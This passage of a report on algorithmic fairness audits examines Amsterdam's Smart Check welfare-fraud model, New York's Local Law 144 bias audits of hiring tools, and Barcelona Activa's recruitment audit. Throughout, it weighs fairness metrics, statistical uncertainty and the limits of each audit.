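The model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch applicants, but its flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants. This is possible because the groups had different base rates, with about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants carrying the label compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. An investigator who wants flags to be equally reliable for every group will look at the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, while an applicant who has done nothing wrong will care more about the false positive rate, the share of such applicants who are flagged.

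The city chose the false positive share as its fairness measure. Openresearch.amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for its data scientists, contains a decision tree from the University of Chicago for choosing such measures. The first question is whether fairness should concern who gets selected or who suffers errors. Data scientists who built another model for the city wrote on Openresearch.amsterdam that they chose errors because an investigation is a burden that the city should impose only when necessary. The next questions are whether the user trusts the labels, whether the intervention punishes or helps, and which people matter most for equal treatment. Someone who answers "yes", "punishes" and "everyone, whatever the actual outcome" arrives at the false positive share.

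City officials argued that the false discovery rate was mainly about the model's efficiency, while using the false positive share would spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. It requires investigating only the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had done nothing wrong. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a comparison of such measures, accepts that the choice can legitimately take into account what can be observed.

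The measure can hide unequal risks for innocent people. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, which the city would have counted as perfectly fair. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, against 26 per cent for an innocent Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were innocent.

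The city's trust in the labels is harder to defend, because it admitted they were open to interpretation. All three error-based measures depend on the labels. If investigators were mistaken about just 34 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants they judged investigation-worthy, the false discovery rate would be about the same for both groups. In the tree, users who don't trust the labels reach a different test, of whether the result would change if the same person belonged to another group. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector and found that they hardly ever use such tests, which are difficult to apply.

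### What the impossibility result rules out

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several fairness measures cannot all be equal across groups with different base rates, except under narrow conditions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) restates the result and warns that reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

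Her proof rests on an identity. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *d* the false discovery rate, and *t* the share of investigation-worthy people whom the model finds. Then:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)] × *t*

If two groups have the same *d* and *t* but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or finds nobody. In Amsterdam, *t* was about 44 per cent for Dutch applicants. If *d* and *t* had been the same for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 43 per cent, close to the actual 44 per cent. Nearly all of the gap in false positive rates would therefore be expected from the difference in base rates, and so depends on whether the labels were right.

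Lighthouse Reports goes further and states that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The theorem doesn't imply this. Suppose a better model made half as many wrongful flags in both groups and found just as many investigation-worthy cases. The gap between the groups would narrow on all four measures:

- share flagged, from 18.5 to 16.5 percentage points
- false discovery rate, from 6.3 to 4.7 points
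- false positive share, from 4.0 to 2.0 points
- false positive rate, from 18.0 to 9.0 points

Even without a better model, a city can often improve on several fairness measures. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted the outputs of trained models and improved three kinds of fairness at once with little loss of performance. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) found that many models come close to equality on several measures if practitioners tolerate small differences.

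However, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that a score can come arbitrarily close to meeting all of the paper's fairness conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This is compatible with the finding by Bell and colleagues because they accept larger differences.

Some combinations of fairness metrics are possible but unattractive. *Fairness Metrics* considers equalising both the share of applicants flagged and the reliability of a flag between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. With Amsterdam's base rates, the model would have to be about a fifth less likely to find a case worth investigating if the applicant was not Dutch. Officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

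### Reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

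The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few developers do. They were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women.

The model was trained on the caseworkers' own cases, yet it reversed their bias. This may be because the training data included only people whom the city had investigated, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing, and the model would learn that Dutch applicants were a lower risk.

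To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the "investigation-worthy" label, which should have made the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with a need for investigation.

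The correction worked by the city's measure, making the false positive shares of the two groups almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and this difference, which the city had not examined, also grew substantially.

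The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved investigation.

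The model probably led to extra investigations because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This would have made its risk scores far too high. As a rough example, if half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real ones deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would mean a true chance of only about 9 per cent. The mismatch was probably smaller, since flags in the pilot were about as reliable as the caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have contributed to the reversal. If the difference it removed was partly real, the corrected model would underestimate the risk for one group and overestimate it for the other.

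### Two accounts of the pilot

*Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an article for the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the same model as both biased and ineffective.

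The claims about performance conflict. Suppose caseworkers sent 100 people to the investigators and half had done nothing wrong. If the model sent 130 and was right equally often, the number of people wrongly investigated would rise from 50 to 65, so it can't also have fallen unless the two accounts count different things. They may. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation, so the number of flags would differ from the number of investigations. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model at the start of the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city nothing to compare it with.

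Lighthouse Reports has stronger evidence on performance than Goelzer, who gives no figures. Lighthouse explains how it analysed its counts for each group, though these also came from the city.

The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because a pilot of 1,600 applications can show a difference without establishing its cause. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a 22 per cent higher risk for women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, the relative difference would be the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in 30. "Inconclusive" could be a fair description of the first result but not the second.

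### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council was an official advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The Smart Check team gave it a detailed presentation in late 2021, covering the data, the variables and a bias analysis, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The first test results came two months later, and the pilot a year later.

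It argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that the model would add little value. It objected, too, to the city using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The development team removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed that the council would never have supported the project because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. Goelzer presents the episode as a success for participation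 because the advice improved the model and the city eventually abandoned it. But for more than a year, the city treated advice against the project as suggestions for improving it.

Some of the council's objections could be tested in a pilot, and others could not.

| Objection | Could the pilot test it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The variables discriminate | Partly | The city removed age; differences by nationality and sex appeared anyway |
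| The model adds little value | Yes | Lighthouse Reports found hardly any improvement over caseworkers; the city's account reports one |
| The use of personal data is disproportionate | No | The city went ahead |
| There is no democratic control | No, but records can | The city told its elected councillors about the project only in March 2023, after years of work |

The council foresaw a risk of discrimination, but its warning was about age. The pilot showed higher risks for women and for Dutch nationals, which nobody seems to have expected. A general warning of bias is also likely to come true, because with enough groups and measures, at least one group will nearly always be worse off. The council's doubt about the model's value was a better prediction, if Lighthouse Reports is right about the results.

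No fairness measure could have resolved its main objection. Even if every group had suffered errors at the same rate, the city would still have been scoring everyone's personal data to find a few irregularities. This objection is legally relevant. Weerts explains that in the Netherlands, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is legal only if its aim is legitimate and the means are suitable, proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary. A pilot can help show whether the means are suitable, but someone has to judge whether they are proportionate.

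The council's case on this point had weaknesses. Its figure of 3 per cent covers only fraud, while the model also looked for serious errors, which can leave people in debt if the city notices them later. Caseworkers already read every application, so applicants would face scrutiny even without the model. And 15 representatives can't establish what most of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients wanted, though they could speak well to what being investigated is like and how little trust there was between recipients and the city. The city's handbook recommends asking a representative sample of affected people what they consider fair before choosing a fairness measure. The published accounts of the consultation describe the city asking about the variables and whether to use the model, but not about which measure to choose.

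Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) abolished the council, following a proposal that the city's executive made in December 2023.

### De Zwart's recommendation and the decision to stop

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city informally since about 2021, reached the same conclusion as the council. In a letter to officials, he criticised the reweighting because a model can treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing cannot rule this out in practice, because even six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 combinations, and the pilot's 1,600 applications would average only 25 per combination.

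In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city stop. He argued that using the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether data about people's past could ever be a legitimate basis for judging what they would do next.

Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and accepted the alderman's decision on 17 April. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model selects cases better than staff and treats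 groups more equally.

### Whether to build at all

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it also meant returning to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. No human process could meet a standard requiring certainty that it does not discriminate. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

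Weerts cites the same problem beyond Amsterdam, in checks on Dutch students who received a grant for living away from home. Staff who decided manually which students to visit chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin.

The attempt was also reasonable in several ways. Wrongful investigations were already common, and until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home. The city spent about €535,000 on the project. It estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. It looked for bias before the pilot, published what it was doing and stopped when the results were poor. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

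Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory, and said the council had always thought so. But she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients faced. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. An audit that compares a model only with the current process leaves out alternatives like these.

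Dutch institutions still disagree about whether governments should profile people in this way. In June 2026 the Dutch standards body published a voluntary guideline for profiling algorithms, which 35 organisations helped to develop. According to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), an article by a research institute that took part, one of the minimum requirements is demographic parity, which means that the model should select a similar share of every group. An organisation that finds a significant difference must justify it or change its approach. Demographic parity is the first of the four measures above, and Amsterdam used a different one. Smart Check's original version flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones (an impact ratio of 0.65), a difference that would have needed justifying. Demographic parity does not rely on investigators' labels, which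 is an advantage where the labels are doubtful, but it also does not measure whether the flags were right.

The same month, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments using algorithms for risk profiling, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*, an article for the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. Amnesty wants public bodies to stop using these algorithms without waiting for a ban.

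De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. Such a model would also make mistakes and process personal data, but someone it wrongly selected might receive an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

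## Hiring tools in New York and Barcelona: auditing the software and auditing the whole process

While Amsterdam's officials chose a fairness measure for their own model, New York City chose one for every employer in the city that screens job applicants with certain automated tools, and ordered those employers to publish the results. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made the city the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. These audits cover little beyond the tool's results. In Barcelona, an auditor followed candidates through the whole recruitment process of a public agency, where people make the decisions at most stages.

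### What the New York law requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

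An auditor doesn't count as independent if they helped develop, sell or use the tool, or if they work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer, as the deployer, is legally responsible for the audit, although most employers lease their tools from vendors. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers, but doesn't have to. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that the city can regulate employers on its own territory but not software companies based elsewhere.

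The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants who move forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

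That result is exactly at the threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb by which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. A ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether the procedure illegally discriminates.

The ratio also does not reflect how many people applied. Even if the tool treated everyone alike, with 100 men and 100 women a gap of ten or more would arise by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 of each, a ratio of 0.8 would almost never arise by chance. In the city's worked example, seven of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

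These 17 women made up less than 2 per cent of the data, and auditors may leave out any group that small. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to drop this exemption because it removes some of the groups most vulnerable to bias. A ratio based on 17 people is almost useless, but if auditors leave the same group out every year, nobody will learn how it fares. Combining several years of data would be a reasonable compromise.

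Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic, because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43, but the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

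The law also doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audits don't have to cover age or disability. Like demographic parity, the impact ratio doesn't measure whether the selections were right.

### Null compliance

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions that people have reached. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Testing the software can't show which employer needs one, because that depends on how much weight recruiters give the score. The employer, who alone knows this, also decides whether the law applies.

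For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the city's last draft of the rule. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the word "substantially" from the definition, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the word, as industry groups wanted.

To test what a job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers to ask for corrections, the researchers counted 18 employers that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates.

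Wright and colleagues argue that these figures can't establish mass law-breaking. An employer with no audit on its website might not use automated tools, might have decided that its tools are exempt, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. An employer with no notice on its website might have emailed one to candidates. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

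The 5 per cent figure (18 of 391) is therefore not a compliance rate. *Applied and Filtered*, the Barcelona audit, wrongly describes the 391 as "covered employers". At the time of the search, 124 of them were not advertising jobs in New York, and it is unknown how many of the others used tools within the law's scope.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers doing the same, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the tools protects applicants if the tools were more biased than the recruiters who replaced them. Nobody knows whether they were, because no law requires employers to measure bias in human screening.

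The law's supporters hoped that applicants would use the audits to decide where to apply. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits actually were. Few people applying for several jobs at once would go to that much trouble.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

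They found that 53 per cent of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In an earlier, smaller collection, Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios, or about 2 per cent, were below 0.8. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios (two by sex, seven by race and 14 for the combinations). If each had a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 40 per cent of audits would contain at least one that did. Employers and critics can therefore both cite accurate figures while giving opposite impressions of how often hiring tools fall short of the four-fifths rule.

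Both figures probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8 for some group, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. Employers have a strong incentive to withhold such results, because breaking the audit law for a whole year could cost at most about $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth much more.

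The audits also leave out applicants whose sex or race the employer doesn't know. This happened in 83 per cent of audits, and in several the applicants left out far outnumbered those included. The law requires employers to publish how many people were left out, but not how many of them the tool selected.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a comfortable ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex.

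| Assumption about the 40 | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the law allows | 45 of 100 (45%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.90 |
| All women, none selected | 45 of 140 (32%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.64 |
| All women, all selected | 85 of 140 (61%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.21 |
| All women, 10 selected | 55 of 140 (39%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.79 |
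| Half women and half men, 5 of each selected | 50 of 120 (42%) | 55 of 120 (46%) | 0.91 |

Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each published ratio as in the second and third rows, by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. At the bottom of their ranges, 70 per cent of the ratios fell below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, 28 per cent of the ratios fell below 0.8.

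This shows that many of the published passes are uncertain, but it does not show that many are wrong. The 70 per cent figure was calculated by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the missing applicants belonged to it and that the tool rejected every one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits also report the selection rate among the missing applicants, which may help to narrow the range but would not always be enough. In the example, with ten of the 40 selected, the ratio would be 0.79 if all 40 were women, but 0.63 if the ten selected were men and the 30 rejected were women.

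Other problems make the ratios hard to interpret. An employer may rely on data pooled from several companies, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. The audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue appear to share some results, so an applicant to one of these companies can't tell what results the tool produced there. About one report in six used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. One auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, so the results can't show how the tool treats real people. The law defines the ratio as a comparison with the most-selected group, so it can't exceed 1. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1 because the auditors had compared groups with something else.

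### What the auditors said

Published reports don't show how auditors got their data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, and found that getting the data was harder than doing the calculation. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. Auditors said that vendors worried about trade secrets and that non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer blocked access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data for a proper audit.

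The rules also leave auditors a lot of freedom in choosing data. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city prohibits guessing an applicant's race or sex, but auditors said people still do it, often from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. If an employer also assumes that half the people it selected were women, the result is a perfect ratio of 1.

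The auditors also disagreed about what their job was. Some thought an auditor should only assess, as in financial auditing, while others sold advice to the companies they audited. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had early audits done by another of their own departments, on the theory that this department was independent. Such an audit would break the city's rule, which excludes the employer's own employees.

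Some interviewees saw benefits that the ratios don't measure. One said the audits had led clients to describe their AI systems in a single document, which gave other staff a way to discuss how the company used them. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

These accounts come from people who sell audits, in the first months of a new market, and some auditors refused to take part. The studies of the law also overlap, because Jacob Metcalf and Briana Vecchione worked on both the interviews and the Cornell search. Some of the interview study's researchers had commented on the draft rule as campaigners. But Gerchick and colleagues read the published audits and found random scores and missing applicants, which supports the interview study's account of weak data.

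### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the department that enforces the law had performed from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

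One company can account for several instances, so the 17 instances don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. They are also only potential violations, because whether a missing audit breaks the law depends on how the employer uses its tool. But the difference between one and 17 suggests that the city's low count reflects how it looked for problems rather than how employers behaved.

The audit made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI, which is one of the busiest auditors under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement, advises employers to prepare for it.

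The requirements themselves don't seem to have changed. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its page for employers and the public, still listed the original law and rule with no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders only a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further in one respect. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that since January 2026 the state's human rights law has explicitly prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way, as well as requiring them to give notice.

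### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform, to find candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered*, which Gemma Galdón-Clavell published in August 2026, examines about 497,000 entries from the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The study divides the agency's work into seven stages.

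1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst, who handles it alone.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, which matches and ranks the candidates' profiles.
5. TalentClue returns some of the profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

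An audit of the software alone would concentrate on the fourth and fifth stages. Galdón-Clavell found that the agency could not account for much of what happened at the other stages either. Analysts keep no record of the keywords they choose, the filters they apply or their reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, so an analyst could exclude every woman from a search without leaving a trace. The audit reports no evidence that anyone did this, but the agency would have no way of knowing.

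The agency knows just as little about the software. TalentClue has not told the agency or the auditors how it matches and ranks people, how much weight it gives each factor, or whether it has ever tested for bias. Employers' auditors in New York also struggled to get data from vendors. The Barcelona agency is a public body, and it had relied for years on rankings that it couldn't explain to the people it ranked. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies make access to this information a condition of buying such a system, which is when they have the most power to insist on it.

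### Equal overall, unequal in the middle

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. The impact ratio is about 0.93, and the difference is not statistically significant. The audit's shortlisting results, broken down by type of job, show a different pattern.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
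| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men when competing for part-time and low-paid jobs, but worse when competing for other jobs. Within 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies that the agency matched to women paid less than those it matched to men, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

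Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York audit would have missed all this and found the system non-discriminatory. This is only partly right, because New York's law doesn't require auditors to decide whether a system discriminates. The comparison also changes both the type of audit and the outcome measured, since the reassuring figure is about hiring and the worrying ones are about shortlisting. The hiring figure is weaker evidence because the agency doesn't systematically collect information on what employers do with its shortlists.

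A New York audit could have looked at shortlisting. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law leaves open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18 per cent of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. The impact ratio for women was between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on which sex was nearer to 18 per cent. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9 per cent and the gap to 1.3 points, which gives a ratio of about 0.86. An annual audit that only divided one shortlisting rate by the other would have flagged the gap in 2017. In 2022 it would have missed any gap in mid-salary jobs, because the law doesn't require results by salary.

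The improvement is a reason to audit repeatedly. Nobody is known to have retrained the software or tried to close the gap, so the agency can't say why it narrowed or whether it will stay narrow.

### How far to trust the Barcelona figures

The records do not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. If the men who applied for mid-salary jobs had more relevant experience, some or all of the gap could be legitimate. If the women did, 0.786 understates their disadvantage. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges this and does not claim to know how much of the gap comes from the candidates, the software or the analysts.

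The statistical tests are also less conclusive than they look, because they treat each of the 497,000 entries as independent evidence. One person can appear in many entries, as the volunteers did in the police facial recognition test.

Several of the audit's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 24 per cent of records lack the candidate's gender, but also that men and women have more than 240,000 entries each, which would be at least 97 per cent of the total. It reports 242 non-EU candidates and says the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of them to employers, which would be less than one person. The audit treats its results on country of origin as only indicative, but they need correcting before anyone relies on them.

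The most striking result is the complete absence of people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. It is hard to believe that an employment service had no older clients for five years. According to the audit, someone may have removed them when preparing the data, in which case we can learn nothing about recruitment from their absence.

The data are four years old, and TalentClue and the agency may both have changed since. The EU funded the research, but Galdón-Clavell has a commercial interest in its conclusions. She runs Eticas.ai, which audits AI systems and sells software for monitoring them, and the audit recommends continuous monitoring. The firm also sells a cheaper product for complying with the New York law, so it makes money from both kinds of audit.

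The finding about missing records holds up against nearly all of these objections because it doesn't depend on the numbers. But the audit takes this finding no further. Galdón-Clavell maps what analysts are supposed to do, but doesn't report watching them search or asking them how they choose keywords. The Barcelona analysts' habits therefore remain unknown, whereas observers in the Met's control room could connect wrong stops to particular habits.

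### Narrow audits and audit-washing

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) makes the best argument for narrow audits. Most of the team work at BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits. They want audits of algorithms to resemble audits of company accounts. The auditor would check evidence against fixed public criteria and declare a pass or a fail. Because every auditor would ask the same questions, readers could compare the results, and a company with hundreds of algorithms could afford to have them all checked.

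Lam and colleagues don't think an impact ratio is enough. Their criteria for the New York law also require the company to carry out a risk assessment and to put someone with real influence over the product in charge of bias risks. The risk assessment can also improve the measurement. In their example, if it finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio takes page position into account.

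Critics object that an audit can make a product look trustworthy when the evidence is thin, which they call "audit-washing". Gerchick and colleagues found several cases. One dashboard marked every result for a tool in green, although the audit had used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the published audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. They also report that the auditor BABL AI declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing. They cite its audits of a matching tool made by the vendor Eightfold, and they found no published audit in which BABL AI gave a failing result.

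The lack of failures may partly reflect clients who chose not to publish them. The word "passed" is a bigger problem. The criteria that Lam and colleagues published require a company to calculate and disclose its impact ratios properly but don't require those ratios to reach 0.8, so a tool could pass with a ratio of 0.5. An auditor would understand this, but a job applicant would probably take "passed" to mean that the tool is fair.

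Standard numbers are useful because they let researchers compare audits. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse 116 audits together only because the law made everyone report the same ratio, and they used those numbers to expose the audits' weaknesses. Nobody can compare the Barcelona audit with another agency's in this way. It also needed five years of records and the agency's cooperation, which would be hard to get from each of New York's many thousands of employers.

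Most of the problems in New York had little to do with the audit's narrow scope. The city could require employers to report results from their own applicants, at the cut-off they actually use, including how many people of unknown race or sex they selected. It could publish every audit in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and bar auditors from announcing a "pass" that doesn't depend on the result. To deal with null compliance, it would also have to require employers that use these tools but consider themselves exempt to say so and explain why. These changes would make a narrow audit a cheap and fairly reliable way to flag problems. Without them, the charge of audit-washing is fair.

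Even a good ratio can't reveal a filter that removes older candidates before anyone counts them, or explain why a gap exists. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and examine them in depth, running each system alongside its developers to check that the data were genuine. If those examinations also covered the recruiters, the city could study the whole hiring process in a sample of cases without paying to do so everywhere. Employers would still need to keep records. Barcelona Activa could have calculated a ratio of about 0.7 in 2017, but it could not have found the reason for it because it had no log of its analysts' keywords and filters.

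## Medical AI: test scores and what happens with patients

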